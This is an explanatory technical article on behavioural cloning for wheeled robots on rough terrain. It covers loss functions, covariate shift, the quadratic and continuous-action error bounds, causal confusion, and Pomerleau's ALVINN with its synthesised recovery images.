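# Behavioural cloning of human driving for robots on rough ground: how it works, how it fails and how failures are limited

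## What behavioural cloning is, and what rough ground adds

Behavioural cloning trains a controller for a robot or vehicle from recordings of a person driving it. While the person drives, a computer stores the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a function to these pairs, so that the function returns a command like the person's when given sensor readings like the recorded ones. This is supervised learning, in which each training example includes the right answer, here the person's command. Methods that teach a machine a task from demonstrations are called imitation learning. Behavioural cloning is the simplest of these methods and one of the oldest. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s.

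Most work on learned driving concerns roads, where the surface is flat and a slightly wrong command usually leaves the vehicle slightly off centre. Rough ground means boulders, steep slopes, loose soil, undergrowth and stairs, where a similar error can wedge a robot between two rocks or tip it onto its side.

### From a recorded run to a controller

Datar, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the Verti-4-Wheeler, a four-wheeled robot about half a metre long, from a commercial off-road model vehicle and described it in *Toward Wheeled Mobility on Vertically Challenging Terrain*. Its indoor test course measures 3.1 by 1.3 metres and consists of loose rocks averaging about 30 centimetres across. The rocks are piled up to half a metre high, more than twice the height of the robot.

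A person drove the robot over the course by remote control, and the team rearranged the rocks several times between runs. The driver saw only the picture from the onboard camera. A driver standing beside the course could have reacted to something the camera never showed, such as a gap behind a rock, and the recording would then have contained commands with no visible cause in the images. The first release of the data holds 64 runs and 70,143 frames. Each frame contains a colour image, a depth image (the distance to the surface at every pixel), the speed of each wheel, the speed over the ground, the settings of the gears and differentials, and the driver's speed and steering commands.

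An *observation* is what the robot senses at one moment, and a *command*, or action, is what the driver tells the robot to do. A *demonstration* is a recorded run with a person or another expert controller in charge. The algorithm learns a *policy*, which is a function from observations to commands. An observation does not capture the full state of the world, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that missing information can degrade performance, and that adding recent past observations to the input can partly make up for it.

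Datar and colleagues tested a policy that used much less than they had recorded. It took in a single depth image, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and output a speed and a steering angle. ResNet-18, a standard image-processing network, condensed the image to 512 numbers, and four further layers turned these into the command. The gear and differential settings stayed fixed.

Training means choosing the network's internal parameters, written θ, so that its commands come close to the driver's. With *M* frames, each a pair of an observation *o* and a command *a*, the quantity to minimise is

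$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_j-\pi_\theta(o_j)\big)^{\top}H\,\big(a_j-\pi_\theta(o_j)\big)$$

π_θ is the policy, and *H* is a diagonal matrix of positive weights that sets how much an error in steering counts relative to an error in speed. If all the weights are one, the formula is the ordinary mean squared error. The algorithm computes the gradient of *L* with respect to θ on a small random batch of frames, moves θ a short step in the direction that reduces *L*, and repeats.

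Three invented frames show the arithmetic. Speeds are in metres per second and steering angles are in radians, with left positive. The weights are 1 for speed and 4 for steering.

| What the depth image shows | Driver's speed and steering | Policy's speed and steering | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground ahead | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.48, 0.02 | 0.002 |
| A boulder rising on the left | 0.20, −0.30 | 0.30, −0.25 | 0.020 |
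| The far edge of a rock, front wheels on top | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.010 |

In the second row, the speed error contributes 0.10² = 0.01 and the steering error contributes 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The mean over the three frames is about 0.011, which training reduces.

Squared-error loss causes two problems on rocky ground. First, the loss depends on the size of an error, not its consequences. Driving 0.1 metres per second too fast adds 0.01 to the loss both on level ground and at the foot of a boulder, though only the error at the boulder is likely to overturn the robot. Second, the loss is lowest when the model outputs the average of the commands the driver gave in similar situations. If the driver passed similar boulders on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half, that average is to drive straight at the boulder.

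### Testing on recorded frames and testing on the ground

Open-loop testing, the easier way to judge a policy, measures its error on recorded frames that it did not train on, without driving the robot. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, in simulation or in the real world, and each command changes what the sensors measure next.

The table above shows why the two can disagree. In the recording, the third frame follows the second because the driver slowed to 0.20 metres per second. An open-loop test presents that third frame regardless of the policy's output for the second. When the policy drives, its command of 0.30 metres per second takes the robot to a different spot, at a different tilt, and the next depth image may be unlike anything in the data. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that all scoring against a fixed record implicitly assumes the robot never leaves the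 situations in the data. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is called *covariate shift*, and theoretical bounds describe how fast the resulting errors can grow over a run.

Measurements from road driving support this. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) trained a varied set of networks to drive in a simulated town and found that prediction error was only weakly related to driving quality. A network with very low error could still drive catastrophically. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives a correlation of 0.39 between mean squared error and closed-loop success. The correlation was above 0.6 for mean absolute error and for two measures that discard small errors.

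Even those better figures dropped in harder conditions. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of a driving model on longer simulated city routes. They used a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The two measures that discard small errors correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56, while errors weighted by the model's own uncertainty correlated at 0.69. They give three reasons for the mismatch between measured errors and driving scores. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so the average hides the rare moments that decide how a run turns out. The same squared error can belong to a safe manoeuvre or to a collision. Small mistakes also propagate once the model is in control.

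The simulator in that study had no potholes or broken surfaces, so Aich and colleagues also trained a radio-controlled car from joystick driving and ran it on an uneven pedestrian road. There, plain error in speed and steering tracked the driving score better than uncertainty-weighted error did. No open-loop measure has been the best predictor of driving in every setting, and more training can lower open-loop error while making the driving worse. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the openpilot driver-assistance software to reconstructed road scenes, longer imitation training on recorded data gave the lowest open-loop error in its group of variants but added the most at-fault failures.

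### Two other ways to learn

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a score instead of copying a driver. Xu, Pan and Xiao (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Wheeled Mobility on Vertically Challenging Terrain*, applied it to the same Verti-4-Wheeler. Their policy learned by trial and error in a physics simulator, on terrain of graded difficulty, with a reward for progress towards the goal and a penalty for excessive roll and pitch. This method needs no demonstrations and exposes the policy to the results of its own mistakes during training, but someone has to write the reward and build a simulator whose wheels grip and slip enough like real ones. A third approach uses demonstrations to infer what the driver prefers. An algorithm looks for a cost map, which assigns a penalty to every patch of ground, that gives the driver's paths a low total penalty. A planner then searches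 the map for a low-penalty path. If the robot drifts, the planner can search again from the new position, whereas a cloned policy has only the commands it copied. However, this approach needs both a map and a planner, and either can introduce errors.

### What rough ground adds

Wheels slip. *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (2024) defines the slip ratio of a vehicle under power as

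$$s=\frac{u_{\text{ref}}-u}{u_{\text{ref}}}$$

where *u*<sub>ref</sub> is the commanded speed and *u* the actual one. A robot that should move at 0.5 metres per second and manages 0.1 has a slip ratio of 0.8; at 1 the wheels turn and the robot stays where it is. On soft ground high slip can end with the vehicle immobile. For a cloned policy the trouble is that the same command no longer produces the same motion, often with no visible warning. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, list what changes on a single forest trail: friction with the condition of the ground, vegetation with the season, shadows with sun and cloud. The Verti-4-Wheeler records both wheel speed and ground speed, and the gap between them reveals slip, but a policy whose only input is a depth image has no access to either.

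The robot's body also tilts, and the camera tilts with it. When a robot climbs, a fixed camera swings up towards the sky just when the view of the next foothold matters most. Datar and colleagues therefore mounted their camera on a motorised joint that holds its pitch steady. The joint doesn't correct roll, so the image still rotates when the robot leans sideways. A familiar rock can then appear at an angle that was not in any demonstration.

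Ditches and drops, which roboticists call negative obstacles, are hard to see because the ground in front hides them. If a camera sits 20 centimetres above the ground and a ditch 30 centimetres wide begins 2 metres ahead, the camera can see only the top 3 centimetres of the far wall, because the near edge blocks the rest. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) points out that this shortens the detection range, often to less than the distance a moving vehicle needs to stop. A drop appears in range sensor data only as a patch without measurements. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) fills such patches with artificial points so that the drop appears in the map, but this can create false obstacles where sensor noise has left a hole.

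Vegetation makes it hard to judge from shape alone where a robot can drive. Tall grass is shaped like a wall but gives way to a bumper, while a rock under leaves looks like flat soil. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) compared three planning systems, none of them trained by behavioural cloning, in simulated grassland and forest. One that judged the ground by its shape ran over a rock in tall grass. On a forest path, it made long detours around passable grass and took 44 seconds, compared with 11.5 for the study's own method. A second system, which had learned from driving data how well the wheels grip, classified a tree as passable because the robot had avoided trees throughout its training runs, so the data contained no collisions with them. Demonstrations by a careful driver lack such collisions too. What counts as an obstacle also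 depends on the robot. Dense shrubs can entangle wheels, and *Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes an indoor test site for off-road robots, notes that one vehicle may get through where another does not. A recording made with one robot therefore reflects that robot's limits.

Some failures on rough ground leave the robot unable to try again. *Learning to Model and Plan for Wheeled Mobility on Vertically Challenging Terrain* (2023) names rolling over and getting stuck as the two dangers on boulders. A stuck robot can sometimes reverse out, but a robot on its roof usually needs a person to recover it, which may end the mission on a remote slope. The demonstrations contain no command that would help, because a competent driver never records one from that position.

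### Why operators choose cloning anyway

A hand-built controller for the rock course would need equations for tyres on loose stone, or a cost function that weighs progress against tilt, and both are laborious to get right. Behavioural cloning needs neither because it learns from demonstrations, which also prove that this robot can cross this ground and take little more than the driver's time to collect. *Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain* (2024) chose cloning for off-trail driving because demonstrations can be collected simply by driving the robot around in varied places.

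*Learning to Model and Plan for Wheeled Mobility on Vertically Challenging Terrain* criticises end-to-end cloning as needing a lot of data, overfitting easily and generalising poorly. It proposes learning only how the vehicle moves over a given surface and leaving the choice of path to a planner. The strength of this objection depends on how much the ground the robot drives on differs from the ground in the recordings, which training loss does not measure.

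### Counting failures

Researchers mostly report closed-loop results as one of three numbers. One is *success rate*, the share of runs that reach the goal, which counts a run that stops just short of the goal the same as one that fails at the start. In the simulations of *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, the system that had learned about grip had a success rate of zero on two forest paths, but it covered 61 per cent of the distance on one and 14 per cent on the other. Success rate also doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. That system's one failure in the grassland came from a faulty estimate of the robot's position, not from its choice of path. Small samples also make the rate uncertain. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent. Average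 times can mislead too, because researchers often compute them over successful runs only, so a method that finishes just one run can look fast if that run was quick.

An *intervention* is a moment when a supervising person takes over or stops the robot. The number of interventions depends on the supervisor as much as on the policy, because a nervous supervisor steps in to prevent mistakes that the robot would have corrected. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures rise, and that a run completed after a takeover is an assisted run even if the robot drove the last stretch alone. A nudge away from a bush also counts the same as a rescue from the edge of a drop.

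*Distance between failures* is the distance driven divided by the number of failures or interventions, so 10 kilometres with four of them gives 2.5 kilometres. It suits long routes better than a success rate does, but it depends on the route, because a kilometre of meadow can mask poor driving on a hundred metres of boulders. A run without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If failures occur at a constant average rate, 3 kilometres without one is still consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true average of one failure per kilometre.

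## Why small imitation errors compound

Because of covariate shift, a cloned policy can make errors far more often when it drives than it did in the situations the demonstrator encountered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting loss in performance grows at most with the square of the number of steps in the run.

### The quadratic bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem with its conditions. A run lasts *T* steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot is stuck. *J*(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and *J*(π\*) is the demonstrator's. A command is wrong if it differs at all from the demonstrator's. ε is the probability of a wrong command, averaged over the situations the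 demonstrator meets during a run.

In the theorem, ε is the policy's true error rate, which can be high even when its error on the training frames is low. The theorem assumes that the policy starts its runs in the same kinds of places as the demonstrator, on ground that responds to commands in the same way. It assumes nothing about what the policy does after a mistake.

The simplest proof follows a run up to its first mistake, for a demonstrator who always gives the same command in the same situation. Let the policy and the demonstrator start from the same spot and meet the same chance events. Until the policy gives its first wrong command, the two runs are identical. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε<sub>t</sub>, the error rate in the situations the demonstrator meets at that step. From there *T* − *t* + 1 steps remain, counting the current one, and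 each can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

because the ε<sub>t</sub> average to ε. One factor of *T* counts the opportunities for a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a single mistake can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum comes to about half the final bound.

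Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow as the square of *T*. But the cost of a run cannot exceed *T*, so the bound is informative only while ε is below 1/*T*. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, which concerns simulated road driving, counts 1,200 decisions in one minute at 20 commands a second. For a drive of that length, the bound is informative only if the error rate is below one in 1,200.

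### Five hundred commands

Suppose a robot receives 5 commands a second for 100 seconds, so *T* = 500, and ε = 0.001 at every step. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or 39 per cent.

If the robot never recovers from its first mistake, step *t* is bad whenever a mistake has happened at or before it. The average number of bad steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{500}\left(1-0.999^{\,t}\right)\approx 107$$

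If the robot always recovers within five steps, counting the mistake itself, the expected number of mistakes is at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. Each mistake spoils at most five steps, so the average is at most 2.5 bad steps. The gap widens as the run gets longer.

| Steps in the run | Bound *T*²ε | Bad steps if the robot never recovers | Bad steps if it recovers within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 62.5 | 29 | at most 1.25 |
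| 500 | 250 | 107 | at most 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | at most 5 |

In this example, the ability to recover matters much more than the accuracy of the copy. Halving the error rate to 0.0005 would lower the number of bad steps from 107 to 58. Recovery within five steps lowers it by a factor of more than 40 with the error rate unchanged.

Ross and colleagues give a second bound that accounts for recovery. It depends on *u*, the most that one wrong command from the policy can add to the total cost of the run if the demonstrator drives from then on. The policy's extra cost is at most *uT*ε. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to *T*. If not, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*.

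In this second bound, ε is instead the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. Plain cloning controls the error rate only in the situations the demonstrator reaches. A driver's skill at getting back on course therefore does not help a policy whose training data never show it. DAgger, which has an expert label the situations the learner reaches, and synthesised recovery data are two ways to supply the missing examples.

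The quadratic bound is far too pessimistic where recovery is easy. Kieto cloned the simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of driving, and the resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, at 72,000 decisions an hour. The paper reports this as an observation, not a measurement, and there were no other vehicles on the road. The recordings began up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off line, so they included small corrections. At every step, the policy's input also included points along the centre of the lane ahead, computed from the car's exact position, so it showed both any drift and the way back. A robot among boulders has no lane centre from which to compute such points.

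### When the length of the run drops out

A later result seems to contradict the quadratic bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) recounts that Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the length of the run may have no adverse effect with a suitable loss function, the log loss. For each frame, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the driver's command. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total over a run measures how probable the policy made the driver's whole sequence of commands.

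Foster and colleagues start their guarantee from the error over a whole run, whereas Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step. Let δ be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. By the argument from the first mistake, the extra cost is at most δ times the highest cost a run can have, with no further factor for length. However, a small error rate per step can produce a large δ over a long run, as in the example of 500 commands, where δ is 39 per cent. A longer demonstration also contains more frames to learn from, and in some problems this is enough to keep δ small however long the run is.

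Both results depend on a policy that can match the demonstrator's command exactly. We can reasonably expect this of a policy that chooses among a few moves in a game, but not of one that steers a robot.

### Steering angles and stability

Steering angle is continuous, so a command of 0.2001 radians counts as a miss if the driver chose 0.2. Simchowitz and colleagues show that from *n* noiseless examples a learner can approximate a gently varying function to within about 1/*n* and still have an expected miss rate, ε, of 1. The quadratic bound then exceeds the worst possible cost of a run, so it rules nothing out. The 0.001 in the worked example must therefore be the share of commands that miss by more than some tolerance. The bound then leaves out smaller errors, and rounding all commands to a grid doesn't solve the problem, because rounding errors can grow too.

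Whether they grow depends on *stability*. Imagine the same robot driven twice with the same commands, the second time from a starting point one centimetre to the side. If the two paths converge, the robot is stable; if they move apart, it is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict version of this idea, in which the gap between any two runs satisfies

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

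Here *x* is the robot's state and *u* is the command, with a prime marking the second run. *C* is a constant of at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The effect of any difference in the starting point or a command shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. With *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.8, if every command pushes the robot 1 centimetre off, the robot still stays within 5 centimetres of the driver's path however long it drives. If gaps instead grow by 5 per cent a step, a single error of 1 centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

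If the robot is stable in this sense while the *learned* policy drives, and the policy's commands vary gently with the state, the extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of the imitation error summed over the run. The multiple does not depend on the run's length. But the demonstrations are evidence of stability only while the driver is in control.

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues relies on this gap. They construct problems in which the robot is stable both when left alone and when the expert drives, and enough data can make the imitation error as small as desired. When a smooth, deterministic policy drives, its error can still be larger than the imitation error by a factor that grows as 1.05<sup>T</sup>, up to a ceiling. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help, and neither does replacing cloning with another training method that learns only from the recordings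 and returns the same kind of policy.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The expert never strays sideways in the part of the problem where the growth happens, so the recordings contain no information about how a sideways deviation develops. Close to the path, a smooth policy responds to such a deviation in proportion to its size, by some factor *a*. In one setting of the construction, if the policy copies the expert along the demonstrated direction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + *a* in the first system and by −0.875 + *a* in the second. These numbers always differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The deviation therefore grows in at least one of the systems, whatever value of *a* training produces, and with the best compromise it grows by about 19 per cent a step in both. An expert in either system uses the value of *a* that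 cancels the deviation at once, but the recordings don't show which value that is.

If the robot may be unstable when left alone and has enough state variables, the error can double at every step, even if the policy is randomised or remembers past states. These worst-case theorems show that such systems exist, but do not establish whether any particular robot is one of them.

Broader demonstrations can limit this compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a smooth expert that keeps the robot stable, with demonstrated states spread smoothly in all directions around the usual path. They prove that, for a given imitation error, the bound on how much worse a policy trained by plain cloning performs than the expert then grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Random disturbances during recording can produce this spread, provided the expert's commands can steer the robot in every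 direction.

### Action chunks and exploratory data

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the system from their proof. As training on squared error continued, the error on held-out data fell but driving got worse. Purely random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone and the effects of those commands fade. A diffusion policy, which produces a command by refining random noise in several stages, did better than plain cloning, and better still when it executed its commands in blocks of four or eight.

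In *action chunking*, the policy outputs several commands at once, and the robot carries them all out before the policy processes new sensor readings. Within a block, the policy can't respond to a deviation, so it can't amplify one either, and a stable system shrinks the deviation in the meantime. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the exponential lower bound. Since a different learning procedure cannot avoid this growth in error, the paper studies action chunking, which changes how the policy acts, and exploratory data collection, which changes what it learns from.

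The drawback of chunking off the road is that it relies on the robot staying stable for a whole block without feedback. At 5 commands a second, a block of eight lasts 1.6 seconds, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time. On the boulder course of Datar and colleagues, the robot would cross more than two average rocks in that distance without responding to the camera.

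### On a slope, on loose soil and at a ledge

None of these theorems comes from off-road driving, but their definitions can be applied to it. Without steering corrections, even a wheeled robot on a flat car park fails the strict test of stability. If its heading is off by one degree, it drifts 1.7 centimetres sideways for every metre it drives. A human driver keeps the robot stable by steering back towards the intended path, and a cloned policy has to learn to do the same.

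On an even side slope, gravity pulls the robot steadily downhill, and the driver offsets this by steering slightly uphill. A policy that steers a little too weakly slides further down with each step. Its distance from the driver's path grows roughly in proportion to the distance travelled, so there is usually time to correct the error, and a policy trained on some corrections has a fair chance of doing so. Near the angle at which the robot tips over, however, two runs that differ by one degree can end with one robot upright and the other on its side, because once the robot's weight has passed over the lower wheels, further tilt strengthens the force tipping it over.

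Loose soil breaks the assumption that the ground responds as it did in the recordings. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out that outside disturbances and errors in the model of the robot change the states it reaches, even if it copies the expert perfectly. They add a separate low-level controller beneath the learned policy to counteract such disturbances, and test it in numerical experiments. On soil, this works only if the wheels have enough grip to carry out the correction.

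Soil can also make deviations grow. A spinning wheel digs itself in, and the deeper it sits, the more it slips. The theory for continuous commands also assumes that the policy receives the system's full state, but a camera often can't distinguish a firm patch from a soft one. More speed may carry the robot over a firm patch but bury its wheels in a soft one. If the driver kept to firm ground, the recordings fit both cases equally well, much as in the proof with two indistinguishable systems.

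Smoothness fails at a ledge, where one centimetre separates a robot that drives on from one that falls, so no finite constant limits how fast two neighbouring runs can separate. The quadratic bound still holds because its proof does not assume smoothness. The table's no-recovery column applies here, since the demonstrator could not recover from the fall either, and *u* is therefore the whole remainder of the run.

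Counting bad steps also understates the harm, because a fall on the last step counts as only one bad step. If every mistake in the 500-command example caused a fall, 39 per cent of runs would end in one, or 22 per cent with half the error rate. A robot can't recover after driving off a ledge, so it has to make fewer mistakes near the edge or keep away from it.

### Repeating the last command

A policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong rule from familiar situations. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so the previous command predicts the next one very well. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver may attend to the timing of the light and to pedestrians, but a policy trained naively on the driver's actions relies on the previous action, which almost always predicts the current one. When the policy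 makes a mistake, that mistake becomes part of its next input.

In *causal confusion*, the policy relies on something that accompanies the right command instead of on what makes that command right. If the driver changes the command ten times in a recording of 500 steps, the rule "repeat the last command" is wrong on only ten steps, an error rate of 2 per cent. But when the same rule drives the robot, the command never changes, so a robot that starts at rest never moves, and one that starts by driving forward keeps going until it hits a rock.

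A milder form of the same fault is enough to bring back the quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a predictor receives the correct previous output during training but its own previous output in use. With an error rate of ε in training, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can reach

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The formula describes a predictor with two possible outputs that copies its last output except for an occasional slip. After a slip, its outputs stay wrong until another slip reverses the error. For *T* = 500 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives an average of about 92 wrong outputs, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always receives the correct previous output.

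Open-loop testing does not expose the fault, because each recorded frame comes with the driver's real previous command. More recordings of the same kind don't fix it either, since drivers hold their commands steady in those as well. Pairing a recorded image with a false previous command tests for the fault more directly. If the output follows the false command regardless of the image, the policy is copying.

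Leaving past commands out of the input, as Kieto did, is only a partial remedy, because that policy still received the car's speed and the last five camera frames, which both carry traces of recent commands. The single depth image that Datar and colleagues used contains much less information about the last command. On loose soil, however, a policy needs the wheel speed to detect slip, and the wheel speed is nearly a copy of the last speed command.

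## ALVINN and DAVE, the first vehicles trained this way

Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s. It steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van that carried cameras, a laser scanner and computers, and that a person could also drive normally. DAVE, a radio-controlled truck half a metre long, used the method off-road in 2003. A good driver's recordings lack examples of recovering from errors, so Pomerleau altered the camera images to make up for this, which works well only where the ground is nearly flat. The DAVE team trained on unaltered recordings, and the truck crashed about every 20 metres in cluttered places.

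### ALVINN's network and the ground it drove on

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained the first version of the network on simulated road images. A program took about six hours to draw 1,200 road scenes in varied weather and light, and training took another 45 minutes. The network then drove the van at 1.8 metres per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in snow, rain and sunshine. But the drawn scenes differed from real ones, as Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. When the drawn roads curved less than the test road, for instance, the network failed on a sharp bend. Off-road scenes would have needed a far more complex drawing program, so Pomerleau turned to recordings of a person driving.

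The later network has about 5,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Its input is an image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 values. Each of five hidden units computes a weighted sum of all these values and passes it through an S-shaped curve. The hidden units feed 30 output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

In training, the target for the outputs is a smooth hill centred on the correct direction. The target for output unit *i* is

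$$x_i=e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is its distance from the correct direction, counted in units. If the correct direction lies halfway between two units, both have a target of 0.98, and the next ones out have 0.80 and 0.54. To steer, the program finds the most active output and takes the centre of mass of the hill around it, which allows finer steering than 30 fixed directions would. Two slightly different road images then require only slightly different outputs, and this makes the task easier to learn.

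The hill also reduces the averaging problem of squared-error training. If the driver passed similar obstacles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the trained outputs should form two low hills, and the program follows the higher one instead of steering between them.

Pomerleau trained a separate network for each setting. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* lists a single-lane dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway with painted lines. Other networks used laser images instead of camera images to follow roads in total darkness and avoid obstacles on and off the road. The networks drove for up to half a mile, until they reached a dead end or a difficult junction. The van could not exceed 20 miles per hour. By the time of his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau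 also had a second, more rugged vehicle and reported speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

The obstacle-avoidance network learned to drive straight over clear ground and to swerve when the laser image showed something in the way. A fixed rule let a separate road-following network steer unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn. Pomerleau reports no failure counts for any of these runs, so they show that the method could work off the road, but not how often it did.

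### Making recoveries out of a good driver's images

A good driver keeps the van near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain almost no images from a van that has strayed towards the verge, and no examples of the steering that would bring it back. The network will sometimes stray when it drives, and because it has never learned to return, its total error can grow quadratically with the length of the drive, as the T²ε bound allows. The driver could weave on purpose to record corrections, but a network trained on the whole recording would also learn to steer off the road.

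Pomerleau produced the missing examples in software while the person drove.

1. The program takes one camera image, reduces it to 30 by 32 pixels and notes the driver's steering direction.
2. It makes 14 altered copies. Each approximates the view from a van up to 1.25 metres to the left or right of the real one, with its heading turned by up to 6 degrees.
3. For each copy, it computes the steering that would bring the displaced van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead.
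4. It adds the original and the 14 copies to a store of 200 examples, where they replace older ones with similar steering directions.
5. It runs one round of training on all 200 examples and takes the next image.

About 50 rounds were enough, which took five minutes with a person driving at about 4 miles per hour. The 50 real images, one for roughly every 11 metres of road, became 750 training examples.

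The replacement rule in step 4 keeps examples of bends in the store during a long straight stretch, because new examples replace old ones with similar steering directions. A network trained only on the latest images would lose the ability to take bends. Pomerleau also describes a variant with sideways shifts only, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres. It replaced the ten stored examples that had the lowest error and five more chosen at random. The random replacements gradually removed examples in which the driver had briefly steered wrongly.

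The correction in step 3 is simple geometry if the van follows a circular arc that starts along its current heading. Let *d* be the distance from the van to the target point, and let *y* be how far the target lies to the left of the line along which the van is pointing. The radius of the arc is then

$$r=\frac{d^2}{2y}$$

Suppose the driver is going straight and the target lies 10 metres ahead, a distance chosen here for illustration.

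| Position and heading in the altered image | Corrected steering label |
|---|---|
| On the driver's line, facing ahead | Straight |
| 1 metre to the right, facing ahead | Left, on an arc of radius 50 metres |
| On the driver's line, turned 6 degrees to the right | Left, on an arc of radius 48 metres |
| 1 metre to the right, turned 6 degrees to the right | Left, on an arc of radius 25 metres |

The program derived the three left-turn commands from the driver's single straight one, assuming the driver would have wanted to reach the same point from the displaced position. This assumption is nearly always correct on a road.

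### Why shifted images need flat ground

To draw the view from one metre to the side, the program has to know how far away everything in the image is, because nearby objects move across the picture more than distant ones. A single camera does not measure distance. Pomerleau used the known height and angle of the camera above the ground plane instead. If the ground is flat and the camera looks level, a ground point that appears *v* pixels below the horizon must move sideways by

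$$\frac{s\,v}{h}$$

pixels when a camera at height *h* moves sideways by *s*. Every pixel in a row then moves by the same amount, and the rows at the bottom of the image move most.

The formula is correct only for points at ground level. It moves a point at height *k* by 1 − *k*/*h* of the correct amount, where *h* is the height of the camera. For a camera 2 metres up on a van, the top of a 10-centimetre kerb moves 95 per cent as far as it should, and the difference would hardly show in an image of 30 by 32 pixels. For a camera 20 centimetres up on a small robot, the top of a 15-centimetre rock moves only a quarter as far as it should, while its base moves correctly, so the rock leans over in the altered image. The floor of a ditch 20 centimetres deep moves twice as far as it should.

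Tilt adds to the error. If a front wheel on a stone raises the robot's nose by 5 degrees relative to the ground ahead, the ground appears lower in the image and the formula places it too close. A point 2 metres away then moves nearly twice as far as it should. A laser range image avoids some of this error because it contains the distances, but neither sensor records the ground hidden behind a rock, which the displaced robot might see.

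The corrected steering label is valid only if the vehicle can drive from the displaced position to the target. The lane one metre to the side of the van is drivable, but a robot among boulders may have a boulder that close to its side, and the computed arc may run through it.

Shifting an image also leaves the scenery unchanged, and this caused a failure on a dirt road that looked much like the ground beside it but had a distinct ditch on the right. Pomerleau's network drove the road well in the direction it was trained on, but in the other direction the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. Analysis showed that the hidden units responded only weakly to the road and strongly to the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. Every shifted copy had shown the ditch in the same place relative to the road, so the copies did not train the network to rely on the road instead.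 Training in both directions would have helped.

### Rebuilding the image to judge reliability

A vehicle that uses several networks, each trained for a different setting, needs a way to choose the one that suits the ground ahead and to detect when none does. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* does this by exploiting the network's small size. Five hidden units can't represent every detail of a 960-pixel image, so they learn to encode whatever varies most across the training images, such as the position of the road edges, and they encode unfamiliar scenes badly.

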